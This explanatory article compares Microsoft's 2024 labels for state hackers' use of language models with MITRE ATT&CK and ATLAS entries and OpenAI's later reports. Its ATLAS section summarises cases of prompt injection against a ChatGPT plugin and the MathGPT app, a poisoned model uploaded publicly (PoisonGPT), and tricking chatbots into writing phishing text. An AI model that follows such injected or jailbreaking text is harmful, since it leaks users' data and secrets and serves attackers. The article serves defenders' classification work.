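# Microsoft's LLM-themed attacker techniques and their place in MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS

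## ATT&CK and ATLAS before February 2024

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer networks, with a numbered entry for each behaviour. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains it. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a smaller companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In February 2024 Microsoft published a list of nine ways attackers were using large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and said it was working with MITRE to add them to one catalogue or the other. Whether they fitted either one depended on what each catalogue was for and what MITRE would accept as an entry.

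### What ATT&CK is for

MITRE first built ATT&CK for its own use. From 2010 it ran a research environment on a live part of its corporate network, where one team imitated known hacking groups and another tried to catch them. To measure the defenders' performance, the researchers needed a common list of what real groups did. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project's design paper, dates the first version, which dealt mainly with Windows networks, to September 2013. MITRE released ATT&CK publicly in May 2015 with 96 techniques, and over the next five years extended it to macOS and Linux, mobile phones, cloud services and industrial control systems.

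In 2017 MITRE also published a separate model of what attackers do before they gain access to a target, such as researching it and preparing tools. It later merged this material into the main catalogue as two stages, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. They matter here because much of what an attacker might ask a chatbot to do is preparation.

In a 2020 survey by the University of California at Berkeley and the security company McAfee, more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security response programmes, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses it too, as Beard (2025) notes in *MITRE plans to restructure threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework update*. Defenders write detection rules for its entries and look for entries their rules don't cover. Testers who play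 the attacker use it to design exercises, and buyers use it to compare security products.

All of this depends on the shared IDs. Security companies track the same hacking group under different names, and each describes the same act in its own words. If two reports both cite T1003.001, the entry for stealing passwords from a particular part of Windows memory, defenders know they describe the same behaviour and can check once whether their own organisation's logs would show it. Analysts can also see which behaviours many groups share and work on those first.

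Strom and colleagues warn against two misuses of ATT&CK. The first is treating a matching set of technique IDs as good evidence of who carried out an attack, since many groups share techniques. The second is expecting to detect everything in the catalogue. For example, attackers run the Windows command that displays a machine's network settings, so an entry covers it, but support staff run it all day, and an alert each time would be useless.

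### One intrusion, entry by entry

Suppose an employee of a manufacturing company receives an email with an invoice attached. She opens the attachment, and some time later the company's documents are in the attacker's hands. An analyst who reconstructed the incident might describe it in ATT&CK's terms like this:

| What happens | Tactic | Technique or sub-technique | ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email with a malicious attachment arrives | Initial Access | Phishing: Spearphishing Attachment | T1566.001 |
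| The employee opens the attachment | Execution | User Execution: Malicious File | T1204.002 |
| The attachment starts a script | Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter: PowerShell | T1059.001 |
| The script takes passwords from memory | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping: LSASS Memory | T1003.001 |
| The attacker gathers documents from the machine | Collection | Data from Local System | T1005 |
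| The documents leave over the attacker's control connection | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel | T1041 |

A *tactic* is the attacker's goal at one stage of the attack. A *technique* is a way of reaching that goal, such as phishing to get initial access. A *sub-technique* is a more specific form of a technique, so phishing with an attachment and phishing with a link have separate entries under phishing. A technique's ID is a T followed by four digits, and a sub-technique's ID adds a point and three more digits to the ID of its parent technique.

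A *procedure* is the particular way in which one attacker carried a technique out. The example that Strom and colleagues give is the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to insert code into a running process and so extract passwords from memory. That is a single procedure, and it touches three entries. Procedures have no IDs of their own. MITRE lists them as examples on the page of the technique they illustrate. (Security people often say "TTPs", for tactics, techniques and procedures taken together.)

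Analysts are supposed to file each act at the most specific level the evidence supports, without guessing at missing details. If a report mentions phishing but does not say whether the email carried an attachment or a link, the right entry is T1566, without a sub-technique. The entry also depends on the attacker's purpose, so deleting files to hide one's tracks and deleting them to cripple the victim are different entries under different tactics.

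Nothing in the table depends on who wrote the email, or with what help.

### What MITRE accepts as an entry

MITRE's main criterion for including a technique is that real attackers have used it. Its *Contribute* page, as worded in July 2026, bases the catalogue on behaviour "observed in real-world malicious intrusions/attacks" and excludes "hypothetical techniques" and "lab-only proofs of concept". MITRE also excludes behaviour known only from exercises in which hired testers play the attacker.

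The design paper by Strom and colleagues, as revised in March 2020, was looser. It sorts behaviour into four grades by evidence of use: publicly reported, reported only in non-public sources, probably happening but underreported, and not reported at all. MITRE could, at its discretion, admit even behaviour in the last grade if testers had published the method and attackers seemed likely to adopt it. Both versions tie the catalogue to incidents for the same reason, which is to keep defenders from spending their limited time on attacks that are too difficult or too useless for anyone to attempt.

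To get a new entry, a behaviour must not only have been used in real attacks but also differ from what the catalogue already contains. The design paper lists what to compare: what the act achieves, how the attacker performs it, who uses it, what it requires, and how a defender would detect and prevent it. If neither the attackers' method nor the defenders' response is different, MITRE usually adds the behaviour to the text of an existing entry.

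Strom and colleagues use SQL injection to show why a common, well-documented technique that real attackers often use may not get its own ATT&CK entry. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a badly secured web form. MITRE treats it as one way of exploiting a flaw in a public-facing application (T1190), because the attacker's goal is the same and the varieties of SQL injection call for much the same detection and prevention. This precedent weighed against creating separate entries for familiar acts done with a chatbot's help.

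ATT&CK also has a limited subject, attacks on computer networks. When other researchers applied its method to disinformation campaigns, MITRE regarded the result as a legitimate use of the method but a separate model. Version 14, in force from 31 October 2023 to 22 April 2024 according to MITRE's *Version History*, widened this scope by adding Financial Theft, Impersonation and Spearphishing Voice (phishing by telephone). Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v14 released* (2023) quotes a MITRE engineer's explanation that such deceptions "may not have a direct technical component". So by the time Microsoft made its proposal, ATT&CK could include acts that left little trace on a computer.

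MITRE's *Updates* (2023) lists 201 techniques and 424 sub-techniques under 14 tactics in version 14 of ATT&CK Enterprise, the part for ordinary corporate and cloud networks. The part for mobile devices had another 72 techniques and 42 sub-techniques, and the part for industrial control systems had 81 techniques. Across all three, MITRE had linked entries to 143 hacking groups and 760 pieces of software.

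### ATLAS and the update of November 2023

ATLAS started from a different worry, that companies were deploying machine-learning systems without asking how someone might attack them. Microsoft and MITRE, with eleven other organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch, released the first version in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), reported that 25 of the 28 businesses the company had surveyed lacked the right tools to secure such systems.

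These attacks included corrupting a model's training data, stealing a copy of the model, and feeding it inputs designed to cause errors. In one case that contributors later submitted, attackers deceived a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, and the losses came to more than $77 million, according to a fact sheet MITRE (2023) issued on 30 November 2023.

Microsoft said the new matrix copied ATT&CK's layout so that security analysts would not have to learn another framework. It was separate because attacks on machine learning are "inherently different from traditional attacks on corporate networks". The two kinds of attack do overlap, and Microsoft had already found attackers combining phishing with methods aimed at the model itself. MITRE handles the overlap with cross-references. Phishing in ATLAS, for example, has the ID AML.T0052 and links to ATT&CK's T1566.

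ATLAS borrows tactics from ATT&CK, but MITRE has mostly rewritten their definitions around an AI target. In the July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), Reconnaissance means gathering information about an AI system, and Defense Evasion means escaping security software that uses AI. Two other tactics, getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it, have no counterpart in ATT&CK.

ATLAS has a lower standard of evidence than ATT&CK because MITRE accepts realistic demonstrations by security researchers and AI testing teams as well as real attacks. That is probably sensible for a young field with few public incidents, but it means that a technique's presence in ATLAS is weaker evidence of what criminals and spies are doing.

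On 6 November 2023 MITRE (2023) announced with Microsoft that ATLAS now covered generative AI, including LLMs. Three case studies from that year supported the new entries:

- In the first, a malicious website could take over a user's ChatGPT session through a plugin and extract the conversation history.
- PoisonGPT was a demonstration in which researchers altered a language model to give false facts and uploaded it to the largest public library of models, where others could download it.
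- MathGPT was an application that answered mathematics questions with the help of the language model GPT-3. Carefully worded input gave access to secrets on its host computer, among them the key with which the application paid for GPT-3.

MITRE says users or security researchers discovered all three. PoisonGPT, at least, would have had difficulty qualifying for ATT&CK under its present rule against lab-only proofs of concept. Livesay (2023) reported in *MITRE updates threat framework to address generative AI, large language model vulnerabilities* that ATLAS had just over 50 tactics and techniques after the update. It was still a small fraction of ATT&CK's size.

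The most important addition was LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), which MITRE created on 25 October 2023. A prompt injection is text that causes a language model to drop its original instructions and follow the attacker's. The attacker can type it directly or plant it in a web page or document that the model will later read.

### Attacking AI and attacking with AI

MathGPT is a clear case of attacking AI. Someone tricks a company's chatbot into misbehaving, and the company bears the loss. ATLAS had an entry for the trick and another, Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000), for running up the company's bill with the stolen key. The people who needed those entries ran the chatbot, so they had the logs and could change the software.

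The attacker could have asked a public chatbot to draft the invoice email from the table in fluent German and a routine tone. The chatbot would be doing what it does for millions of honest users, and the manufacturer that receives the email may own no AI system. The attacker would be using AI to attack an ordinary network.

An analyst at the manufacturer would still file the email under T1566.001, as if a person had written it. The drafting took place earlier, in the Resource Development stage, where ATT&CK version 14 had entries for activities such as acquiring malware and registering web domains but none for getting help from an AI model. An analyst could have stretched the entry for obtaining a software tool (T1588.002) to cover the drafting, but that would have grouped a chatbot with password crackers and network scanners, and a reader would have learned very little from the classification.

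In early 2024, neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS had a good name for using a chatbot to draft phishing emails. There was a respectable case for not adding one. By ATT&CK's own tests of distinctness, a machine-drafted phishing email has the same goal as a human-drafted one, arrives by the same route, and mostly meets the same defences. The manufacturer receiving the email also cannot see the drafting, which happens between the attacker and the chatbot's provider. That last argument is weaker than it seems, because defenders cannot see most of Resource Development either, and MITRE still catalogues it. The provider can see the drafting, and it needs a name for the behaviour if it wants to tell others what hacking groups are doing with its model.

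One ATLAS technique came close to covering the help that LLMs give attackers. Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM (AML.T0052.000), which MITRE created on the same day as the prompt injection entry, is plainly about attacking with AI. Its current text, at least, describes a model that an attacker has instructed to converse with a victim and coax out private information. Drafting an email for a human to send is similar, but most other kinds of help, such as researching a target or debugging a script, are very different.

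The two kinds of attack can also occur together. Many chatbots refuse openly criminal requests, so an attacker may have to trick the model into writing the email. The trick is then an attack on the AI system, and MITRE now includes misusing a model to generate harmful content under direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000). An attacker who asks only for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice does not need a trick, so that entry does not apply.

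## February 2024: Microsoft's list and the five groups behind it

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reported that five hacking groups linked to the governments of Russia, North Korea, Iran and China had been using the two companies' language models. Microsoft profiled each group and added an appendix of nine "LLM-themed TTPs", which it wanted to see included in ATT&CK or ATLAS. OpenAI's companion post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), describes the same activity in a few plain sentences without Microsoft's labels. In a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2024), Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, called the announcement one of the first times, perhaps the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how attackers use AI.

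### How the companies found the activity, and what they did about it

The investigation started from known attackers rather than suspicious chatbot conversations. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups, including 160 that work for states and 50 ransomware gangs, through the online identities and servers they use. It collected activity from infrastructure it already knew belonged to such groups and passed it to OpenAI so OpenAI could look for misuse on its own platform.

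This method makes the attributions fairly credible, but it could not detect groups that Microsoft did not know about or show what the five groups were doing with other companies' models. CyberScoop's *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models* judged that the report probably captured only a slice of the experimentation, because hackers willing to use OpenAI's closely watched service were likely also trying open-source tools, which are harder to monitor. Microsoft described the five groups as a sample, chosen to represent the behaviour that the industry would need to track. The number of groups under a label therefore doesn't measure how common that use of AI was.

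OpenAI terminated the accounts it had identified, and Microsoft disabled all accounts and assets associated with the groups. Microsoft also said it would cut off any state-backed group or criminal syndicate it found using its AI services, and would alert other AI providers when it saw one using theirs. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice-president, told Reuters that the ban applied whether or not a group had broken a law or the terms of service, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft says hackers from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran using its*. China's embassy in Washington rejected the allegations as "groundless smears". Because the ban depends on who the user is, Microsoft could enforce it without classifying behaviour, but it needed a classification to tell other defenders what the groups had been doing.

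Neither company had seen a significant attack that used the models they monitored, or any "particularly novel or unique" technique resulting from attackers' use of AI. "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user," Burt said in the report that Carrier Management carried. OpenAI's findings matched earlier tests with outside experts, in which GPT-4, its best model at the time, gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from tools without AI. Those findings apply only to the models of 2023.

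Some security professionals were unimpressed for a different reason. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, quotes Gary McGraw, a veteran of the field, asking why Microsoft did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Microsoft did promote its Copilot for Security in its own report. But it also stressed that it had found nothing new, which a company exaggerating the threat for commercial reasons would be unlikely to do.

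However, ATT&CK's test of distinctness made the lack of anything new awkward for Microsoft's proposal to MITRE. Microsoft was asking MITRE to add nine kinds of behaviour to the catalogues while reporting that attackers treated AI as "another productivity tool".

### The nine categories

Microsoft said the appendix was meant to give defenders "a common taxonomy" for tracking malicious use of LLMs and developing countermeasures. The right-hand column below shows how many of the five profiles use each label.

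| Label | What it covers | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering usable intelligence on technologies and their potential vulnerabilities | 4 |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts that could serve in an attack, and basic scripting help such as troubleshooting | 5 |
| LLM-aided development | Help with building tools and programs, including malware | 0 |
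| LLM-supported social engineering | Help with translation and communication, probably to make contact with targets or manipulate them | 3 |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding weaknesses in software and systems that an attacker could exploit | 1 |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating and refining payloads, the code that does the attacker's work on a victim's machine | 0 |
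| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Developing ways to make malicious activity blend in with normal behaviour or traffic | 1 |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Finding ways around two-factor authentication, CAPTCHAs and other access controls | 0 |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing and modifying tools, and planning operations | 0 |

An analyst could not use Microsoft's labels to record how much of the work the model had done. Microsoft defines both "LLM-directed" and "LLM-advised" to mean only that an attacker used an LLM for the task, although the first sounds as if the model were in charge and the second as if it only gave an opinion.

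The list also covers only language models, so none of its nine categories includes voice cloning. Yet Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), a briefing released the same day, treats AI-powered fraud as a critical concern and warns that three seconds of recorded speech can be enough to imitate someone's voice.

### What the five groups did

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather. Blizzard stands for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China, as a host explains in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Black Basta and the Use of LLMs by Threat Actors*. Forest Blizzard overlaps with APT28, the group in MITRE's PowerShell example.

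| Group | Linked to | Labels in its profile | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Reconnaissance; scripting | Asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Vulnerability research; scripting; social engineering; reconnaissance | Looked for think tanks and experts concerned with North Korea's nuclear weapons |
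| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Social engineering; scripting; anomaly detection evasion | Generated a phishing email in the name of an international development agency |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Reconnaissance; scripting; social engineering; refined operational command techniques | Generated and refined scripts, possibly to automate its operations |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Reconnaissance; scripting; refined operational command techniques; technical translation and explanation | Translated computing terms and technical papers |

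That makes 17 assignments under seven labels. Scripting appears for all five groups and reconnaissance for all but Crimson Sandstorm.

The groups mostly used LLMs for work they were already doing. Emerald Sleet had spent 2023 impersonating universities and charities to get experts to share their views on policy towards North Korea. It used LLMs to find such experts and to draft text, probably for emails to them. Microsoft labelled these two steps of one campaign separately, as reconnaissance and social engineering, and ATT&CK would also separate them. Crimson Sandstorm, which had long delivered custom malware written with Microsoft's .NET tools, asked LLMs for help with .NET programming.

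Some of the other assignments rest on weaker evidence. Salmon Typhoon asked about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and regional politics, and Microsoft compared these queries to using a search engine. Calling them reconnaissance assumes that the group was preparing an operation, when it may just have been trying out the tool. Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites might have served conventional military operations in Ukraine, which would put them outside ATT&CK's scope. CyberScoop noted that the answers could conceivably also help with attacks on satellite communications there, which Russian groups are known to target. Microsoft concluded that the group was exploring what a new technology could do.

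The labels also don't show whether an attempt succeeded. Salmon Typhoon used an LLM to fix coding errors, and it also asked for code with possible malicious uses, which the model declined to write. Microsoft reported both under scripting.

### Where the profiles and the appendix disagree

Two of the seven labels in the profiles do not appear in the appendix. The first is "LLM-refined operational command techniques". In Charcoal Typhoon's profile, it refers to seeking advanced commands, deeper system access and control over systems, as an attacker does after breaking in. In Salmon Typhoon's, it refers to interest in particular file types and in ways to conceal things within an operating system. The second, "LLM-aided technical translation and explanation", covers Salmon Typhoon's translations. The appendix mentions translation only as a help in approaching targets, so it does not cover translating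 a technical paper in order to read it.

Microsoft gave no reason for either omission. Dropping the operational command label seems more serious, because it was the only label specifically about working inside a network after a break-in. Without it, the appendix mostly covers preparation.

The appendix also lists four categories that Microsoft tied to none of the five groups: aided development, payload crafting, security feature bypass and resource development. Microsoft said the list draws on the profiles "as well as other potential misuse of AI", but did not say whether this other misuse came from attackers it had watched and left out of the report, from testing, or from informed guesswork. On the published evidence, these four categories did not meet ATT&CK's requirement of use by real attackers.

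The profiles contain some behaviour that would have fitted the unused categories. Microsoft wrote that Charcoal Typhoon used LLMs to support "tooling development", which sounds like aided development, but did not give the group that label. Crimson Sandstorm tried to learn how to disable antivirus software. Microsoft filed this under anomaly detection evasion, but security feature bypass looks like a closer match, because disabling antivirus software is different from blending in with normal traffic. So part of the mismatch probably came from inconsistent sorting rather than a lack of observations.

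OpenAI's plainer descriptions show another inconsistency in Microsoft's labels. According to OpenAI's post, the Chinese group Salmon Typhoon researched common ways to hide processes on a system, and the Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm researched common ways for malware to evade detection. Microsoft labeled the first request operational command and the second, though closely related, anomaly detection evasion.

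Microsoft also defined several techniques more narrowly than it applied them. It defined reconnaissance as gathering intelligence on technologies and vulnerabilities, which would exclude Emerald Sleet's search for experts on North Korea. Its definition of social engineering repeats its description of Charcoal Typhoon's activity almost word for word, so it covers translation and communication but not writing phishing emails, the main thing the Iranian and North Korean groups wanted. An analyst working only from the appendix would have trouble reproducing the profiles.

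### The list as a classification

In the body of the report, Microsoft wrote that it was continuing to work with MITRE "to integrate" the items on its list into MITRE's catalogues. In the appendix, it described them as items that "we map and classify" to ATT&CK or ATLAS, as if the mapping already existed. However, Microsoft did not give any item an ID from either catalogue or specify which catalogue it belonged in.

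Microsoft's other statements that day did not settle which framework the list belonged in. In one announcement, it recommended adding its findings to ATT&CK and did not mention ATLAS. In another, *Cyber Signals*, it repeated "ATT&CK or ATLAS". The uncertainty may have arisen because Microsoft and MITRE had updated ATLAS together only three months earlier. But that update covered attacks on generative AI, while all nine items on the new list describe attacks that use AI, so ATT&CK fits them better. Microsoft did name prompt injection, an attack on the model itself, among the activity its research had focused on, but neither the profiles nor the appendix contains an example.

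It is also unclear which level of ATT&CK the items were meant for, because Microsoft called them all "TTPs" without sorting them by level. Two items share their names with ATT&CK tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. MITRE defines Reconnaissance as gathering information for planning future operations, a goal that an attacker can pursue in many ways. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), the ATT&CK matrix as of April that year, has 10 techniques under Reconnaissance, 8 under Resource Development and 42 under Defense Evasion, the tactic closest to Microsoft's anomaly detection evasion. Vulnerability research and payload crafting are much narrower, roughly the size of a technique. The shared names also don't show whether Microsoft meant ATT&CK or ATLAS, because both catalogues have tactics with those names.

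The word "scripting" can cause a different confusion. ATT&CK's Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) covers running commands or scripts, typically on the victim's machine, as the malicious invoice did in the earlier example. Microsoft's label covers getting help to write a script, possibly weeks earlier and on the attacker's own computer. A defender could search the company's logs for signs that commands or scripts were run, but would not see the attacker getting help to write them.

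The list's most practical weakness is that its categories overlap. Suppose a group asks a chatbot to improve a script that will install its malware. The request fits enhanced scripting, and it fits aided development because the script is part of a malicious tool. If the script counts as a payload, the request also fits payload crafting. It fits resource development too, because Microsoft's definition includes modifying tools. ATT&CK avoids part of this problem by putting the narrower behaviour under the broader goal. Its definition of Resource Development, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduces, includes creating capabilities for use in later stages of an attack. Microsoft put aided development and resource development at the same level, with no rule for choosing between them. Two companies could therefore label the same request differently, and adding up their reports would produce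 misleading totals.

Reconnaissance and vulnerability research overlap in the same way. Microsoft classified Charcoal Typhoon's research into vulnerabilities as reconnaissance, but classified Emerald Sleet's questions about Follina, a publicly known flaw in a Windows support tool, as vulnerability research. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) arranges attackers' uses of AI mainly by stage of attack and does not use the 2024 labels. It lists the Follina example under Reconnaissance.

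## 2024 and 2025: one entry from MITRE, and OpenAI's use of the labels

On 11 March 2024, less than four weeks after Microsoft published its list, MITRE created a single ATT&CK entry for attackers' use of AI, T1588.007 (Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence). MITRE released it with version 15 of ATT&CK on 23 April. Between October 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI sorted attackers' requests to ChatGPT under Microsoft's categories, renaming some and adding others.

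### MITRE's entry

T1588.007 is a sub-technique in the Resource Development stage, alongside the entry for obtaining a software tool. With this placement, MITRE settled which catalogue the behaviour belonged in, at which level, and at which stage of an attack, all of which Microsoft had left open. The entry covers attackers who get access to generative AI "to aid various techniques during targeting", according to Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a security company's copy of the page as it stood in April 2026.

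MITRE evidently started from Microsoft's report. It retrieved the report on 11 March 2024, the day it created the entry, and the description includes most of Microsoft's categories as examples of what an attacker might do with the tool. These examples include reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering, vulnerability research and payloads. The description covers evasion only as obfuscation, which means disguising the code of a script or payload. It leaves out Microsoft's category for getting around two-factor authentication and other access controls.

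In the April 2026 text, MITRE also mentions AI-generated images, audio and video as means of fraud and impersonation. This covers voice cloning, which Microsoft's list did not. MITRE probably added the sentence in 2025, since it retrieved the three sources for it in March 2025 and another copy of the entry, Positive Technologies' *T1588.007*, lacks it.

A single entry records less detail than Microsoft's labels. Under T1588.007, the 17 assignments in Microsoft's profiles would become five identical ones, one for each group. An analyst can add a second entry for the task the model helped with, such as T1566.001 for the invoice email, but has to explain the connection between the two in free text.

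The entry's only procedure example in April 2026 was Contagious Interview, a North Korean group that, according to MITRE, appeared to have used AI to generate images and other content for its campaigns. MITRE retrieved the source for this example in October 2025, so the entry may have had no examples for its first year and a half. None of Microsoft's five groups is listed, although MITRE cites the report about them and already had pages for at least two, Forest Blizzard (as APT28) and Emerald Sleet (as Kimsuky). MITRE gives no reason in the entry for leaving them out. The examples are therefore a very poor guide to which groups use AI.

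MITRE says preventive controls cannot easily stop this behaviour because it takes place "outside of the scope of enterprise defenses and controls". It attaches the same note to other Resource Development entries, so the note is not specific to AI. It still gives the manufacturer in the earlier example no way to prevent the drafting of the invoice email.

The entry was a small addition to ATT&CK. MITRE counted 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques in the Enterprise part of version 15, which was one more technique and 11 more sub-techniques than in version 14. MITRE's summary of the biggest changes in version 15 does not mention AI.

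### The argument over separate labels

Microsoft wanted its findings included in ATT&CK to help security operations teams "anticipate and recognize" AI-assisted threats. That is a weak argument for nine labels, because those teams cannot see the attacker's chat with the AI. A better argument starts from the AI companies, because they can see the chat.

OpenAI's investigators Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman, quoted in MSSP Alert's *OpenAI disrupts 20 cyber campaigns using its AI models*, most often found attackers using its models in an "intermediate phase", when they had email addresses and social media accounts but had not yet released finished products such as malware. OpenAI's February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, calls this position a "unique vantage point". Email and hosting companies see an earlier part of an operation and social media companies see a later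 one, while an attacker may use the same chatbot for many different tasks.

In one case from that report, accounts with possible links to North Korea asked ChatGPT to help debug code. The code contained web addresses from which the attackers planned to distribute malicious programs, and security companies apparently did not know them. OpenAI passed the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now reliably detect the programs.

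OpenAI has also been targeted by a group that used ChatGPT. In May 2024 SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, emailed several OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attaching malware. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails. Most targets would have had only the emails as evidence and would have filed them under T1566.001. But according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the company examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and found ChatGPT accounts using it too. The account owners had asked which themes would interest government employees, and how to name attachments so that filters would not block them.

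These cases show that an AI provider has evidence nobody else has. One could infer that it therefore needs its own set of labels, but OpenAI's stated reason for using them was the more modest one of informing other defenders about what it had observed. In the North Korean case, the list of addresses was the useful thing to share, since no label would have helped a security company detect the programs.

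The case against separate labels is also inferred, from MITRE's test of distinctness and from its mitigation note, which places the chat beyond the victim's control. OpenAI's findings support this side too. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found "no evidence of new tactics" and described attackers fitting AI into existing workflows. Many of their requests, such as translating text or modifying code, were in a "gray zone" where the same request could be innocent. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across an account or group, whereas the labels classify requests one at a time.

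T1588.007 is probably enough for a defender at the target organisation. Two AI companies comparing what they have seen would need more specific categories, and Microsoft's labels could work if both companies applied them in the same way. OpenAI's tables are the best available test of whether companies would do so.

### What OpenAI did with the labels

OpenAI's October 2024 report included three hacking cases with tables of activities and labels. For SweetSpecter, OpenAI sorted 12 activities under five labels: five as reconnaissance, two each as vulnerability research, scripting and social engineering, and one as aided development. OpenAI credited the scheme to Microsoft as a proposal for ATT&CK, but headed the column "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", which a reader could easily have taken for a MITRE product. The case study does not mention T1588.007, which MITRE had published more than five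 months earlier.

The counts below come from nine tables in four reports, covering hacking cases and one fraudulent job application scheme. Where OpenAI reworded one of Microsoft's labels, the count is listed under Microsoft's wording.

| Label | Oct 2024 | Feb 2025 | June 2025 | Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scripting | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Aided development | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
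| Social engineering | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Vulnerability research | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Payload crafting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection evasion | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Security feature bypass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource development | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-compromise activity (OpenAI's addition) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure profiling (OpenAI's addition) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategic planning (OpenAI's addition) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

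OpenAI generally offered these activities as examples, so the numbers reflect how it used the labels, not how common each behaviour was. One June table lists nearly the same request twice, for help changing the settings of Windows' built-in antivirus software.

The tables did fix one weakness of Microsoft's list, which had tied four of its categories to no group. Two of those, aided development and payload crafting, now had real cases. The other two remained empty, although one of them, security feature bypass, would have suited some requests at least as well as the labels OpenAI chose. In February 2025 OpenAI filed a request for code to bypass security warnings under aided development. It filed the antivirus requests under anomaly detection evasion, as Microsoft had done with Crimson Sandstorm's.

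#### The three additions

OpenAI first used its post-compromise label in October 2024, in *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), which covers an Iranian-linked group known for attacks on the industrial controllers of water systems. Four of the 17 activities in the report's table come under "LLM-assisted post compromise activity", and all four concern extracting passwords from a computer. The label covers activity that Microsoft's appendix left out when Microsoft dropped its operational command label.

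OpenAI soon applied the new label more loosely. In February 2025 it used the label for research into freely available programs for controlling computers remotely. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its June report, applies it to debugging code that would alert an attacker when the malware had infected a new victim. An attacker can do both before breaking into anything. OpenAI had come to choose the label by when the tool would run, whereas ATT&CK would put building or obtaining a tool under Resource Development.

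The June report added "LLM Guided Infrastructure Profiling" and "LLM-Advised Strategic Planning", both in a table on groups linked to China. In the profiling case, the attackers pasted in text and had the model extract network addresses and computer names. In October OpenAI gave the profiling label to a Russian-speaking criminal who was building and refining the servers and hidden connections for controlling malware. ATT&CK would put profiling someone else's network and building one's own under different tactics.

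OpenAI applied the label "strategic planning" to requests for details of government identity checks and telecommunications infrastructure, although the label looks like part of Microsoft's unused resource development category, whose definition includes "strategic operational planning". The same groups had researched military networks and satellite communications. Microsoft classified Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites as reconnaissance.

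#### The October 2025 wording

In February 2025 OpenAI still described the labels, accurately, as "previously proposed LLM-themed extensions" to ATT&CK. In October it referred instead to "the LLM ATT&CK framework" and linked the phrase to Microsoft's post. That post defines only two of the four labels in the table below the link. Microsoft had never defined the other two, post-compromise activity and infrastructure profiling.

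A second table in the October report, on Chinese-speaking operators, changes two of Microsoft's labels. "LLM-supported social engineering" becomes "LLM-Assisted Social Engineering", which is harmless. The change from "LLM-informed reconnaissance" to "LLM-Assisted Reconnaissance & Discovery" matters more, because ATT&CK treats Reconnaissance and Discovery as separate tactics. Discovery covers what an attacker learns about a network after getting in, while Reconnaissance comes before. OpenAI's combined label loses this distinction, which ATT&CK's users rely on.

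OpenAI also extended the labels to new subjects. Its June 2025 report has a table on people who used ChatGPT to get remote jobs under false identities, in ways consistent with North Korean schemes. OpenAI put fabricated résumés under social engineering, and advice on making a company laptop appear to be in the right country under anomaly detection evasion. It put help with programs that moved the mouse or kept a computer awake under aided development. MITRE's source for its Contagious Interview example is also a report on North Korea's IT workers. OpenAI's table, which needed three labels for this kind of activity, describes it much better than the single ID T1588.007 does.

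### The same question under two labels

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) classifies Emerald Sleet's questions about the Follina flaw as vulnerability research. SweetSpecter asked ChatGPT about specific CVE numbers, the IDs that the security industry assigns to publicly known flaws, and OpenAI classified that as reconnaissance. Follina also has a CVE number, and both groups were looking up published information about known flaws. Microsoft's definition of either label fits both requests, so neither company misread the definitions.

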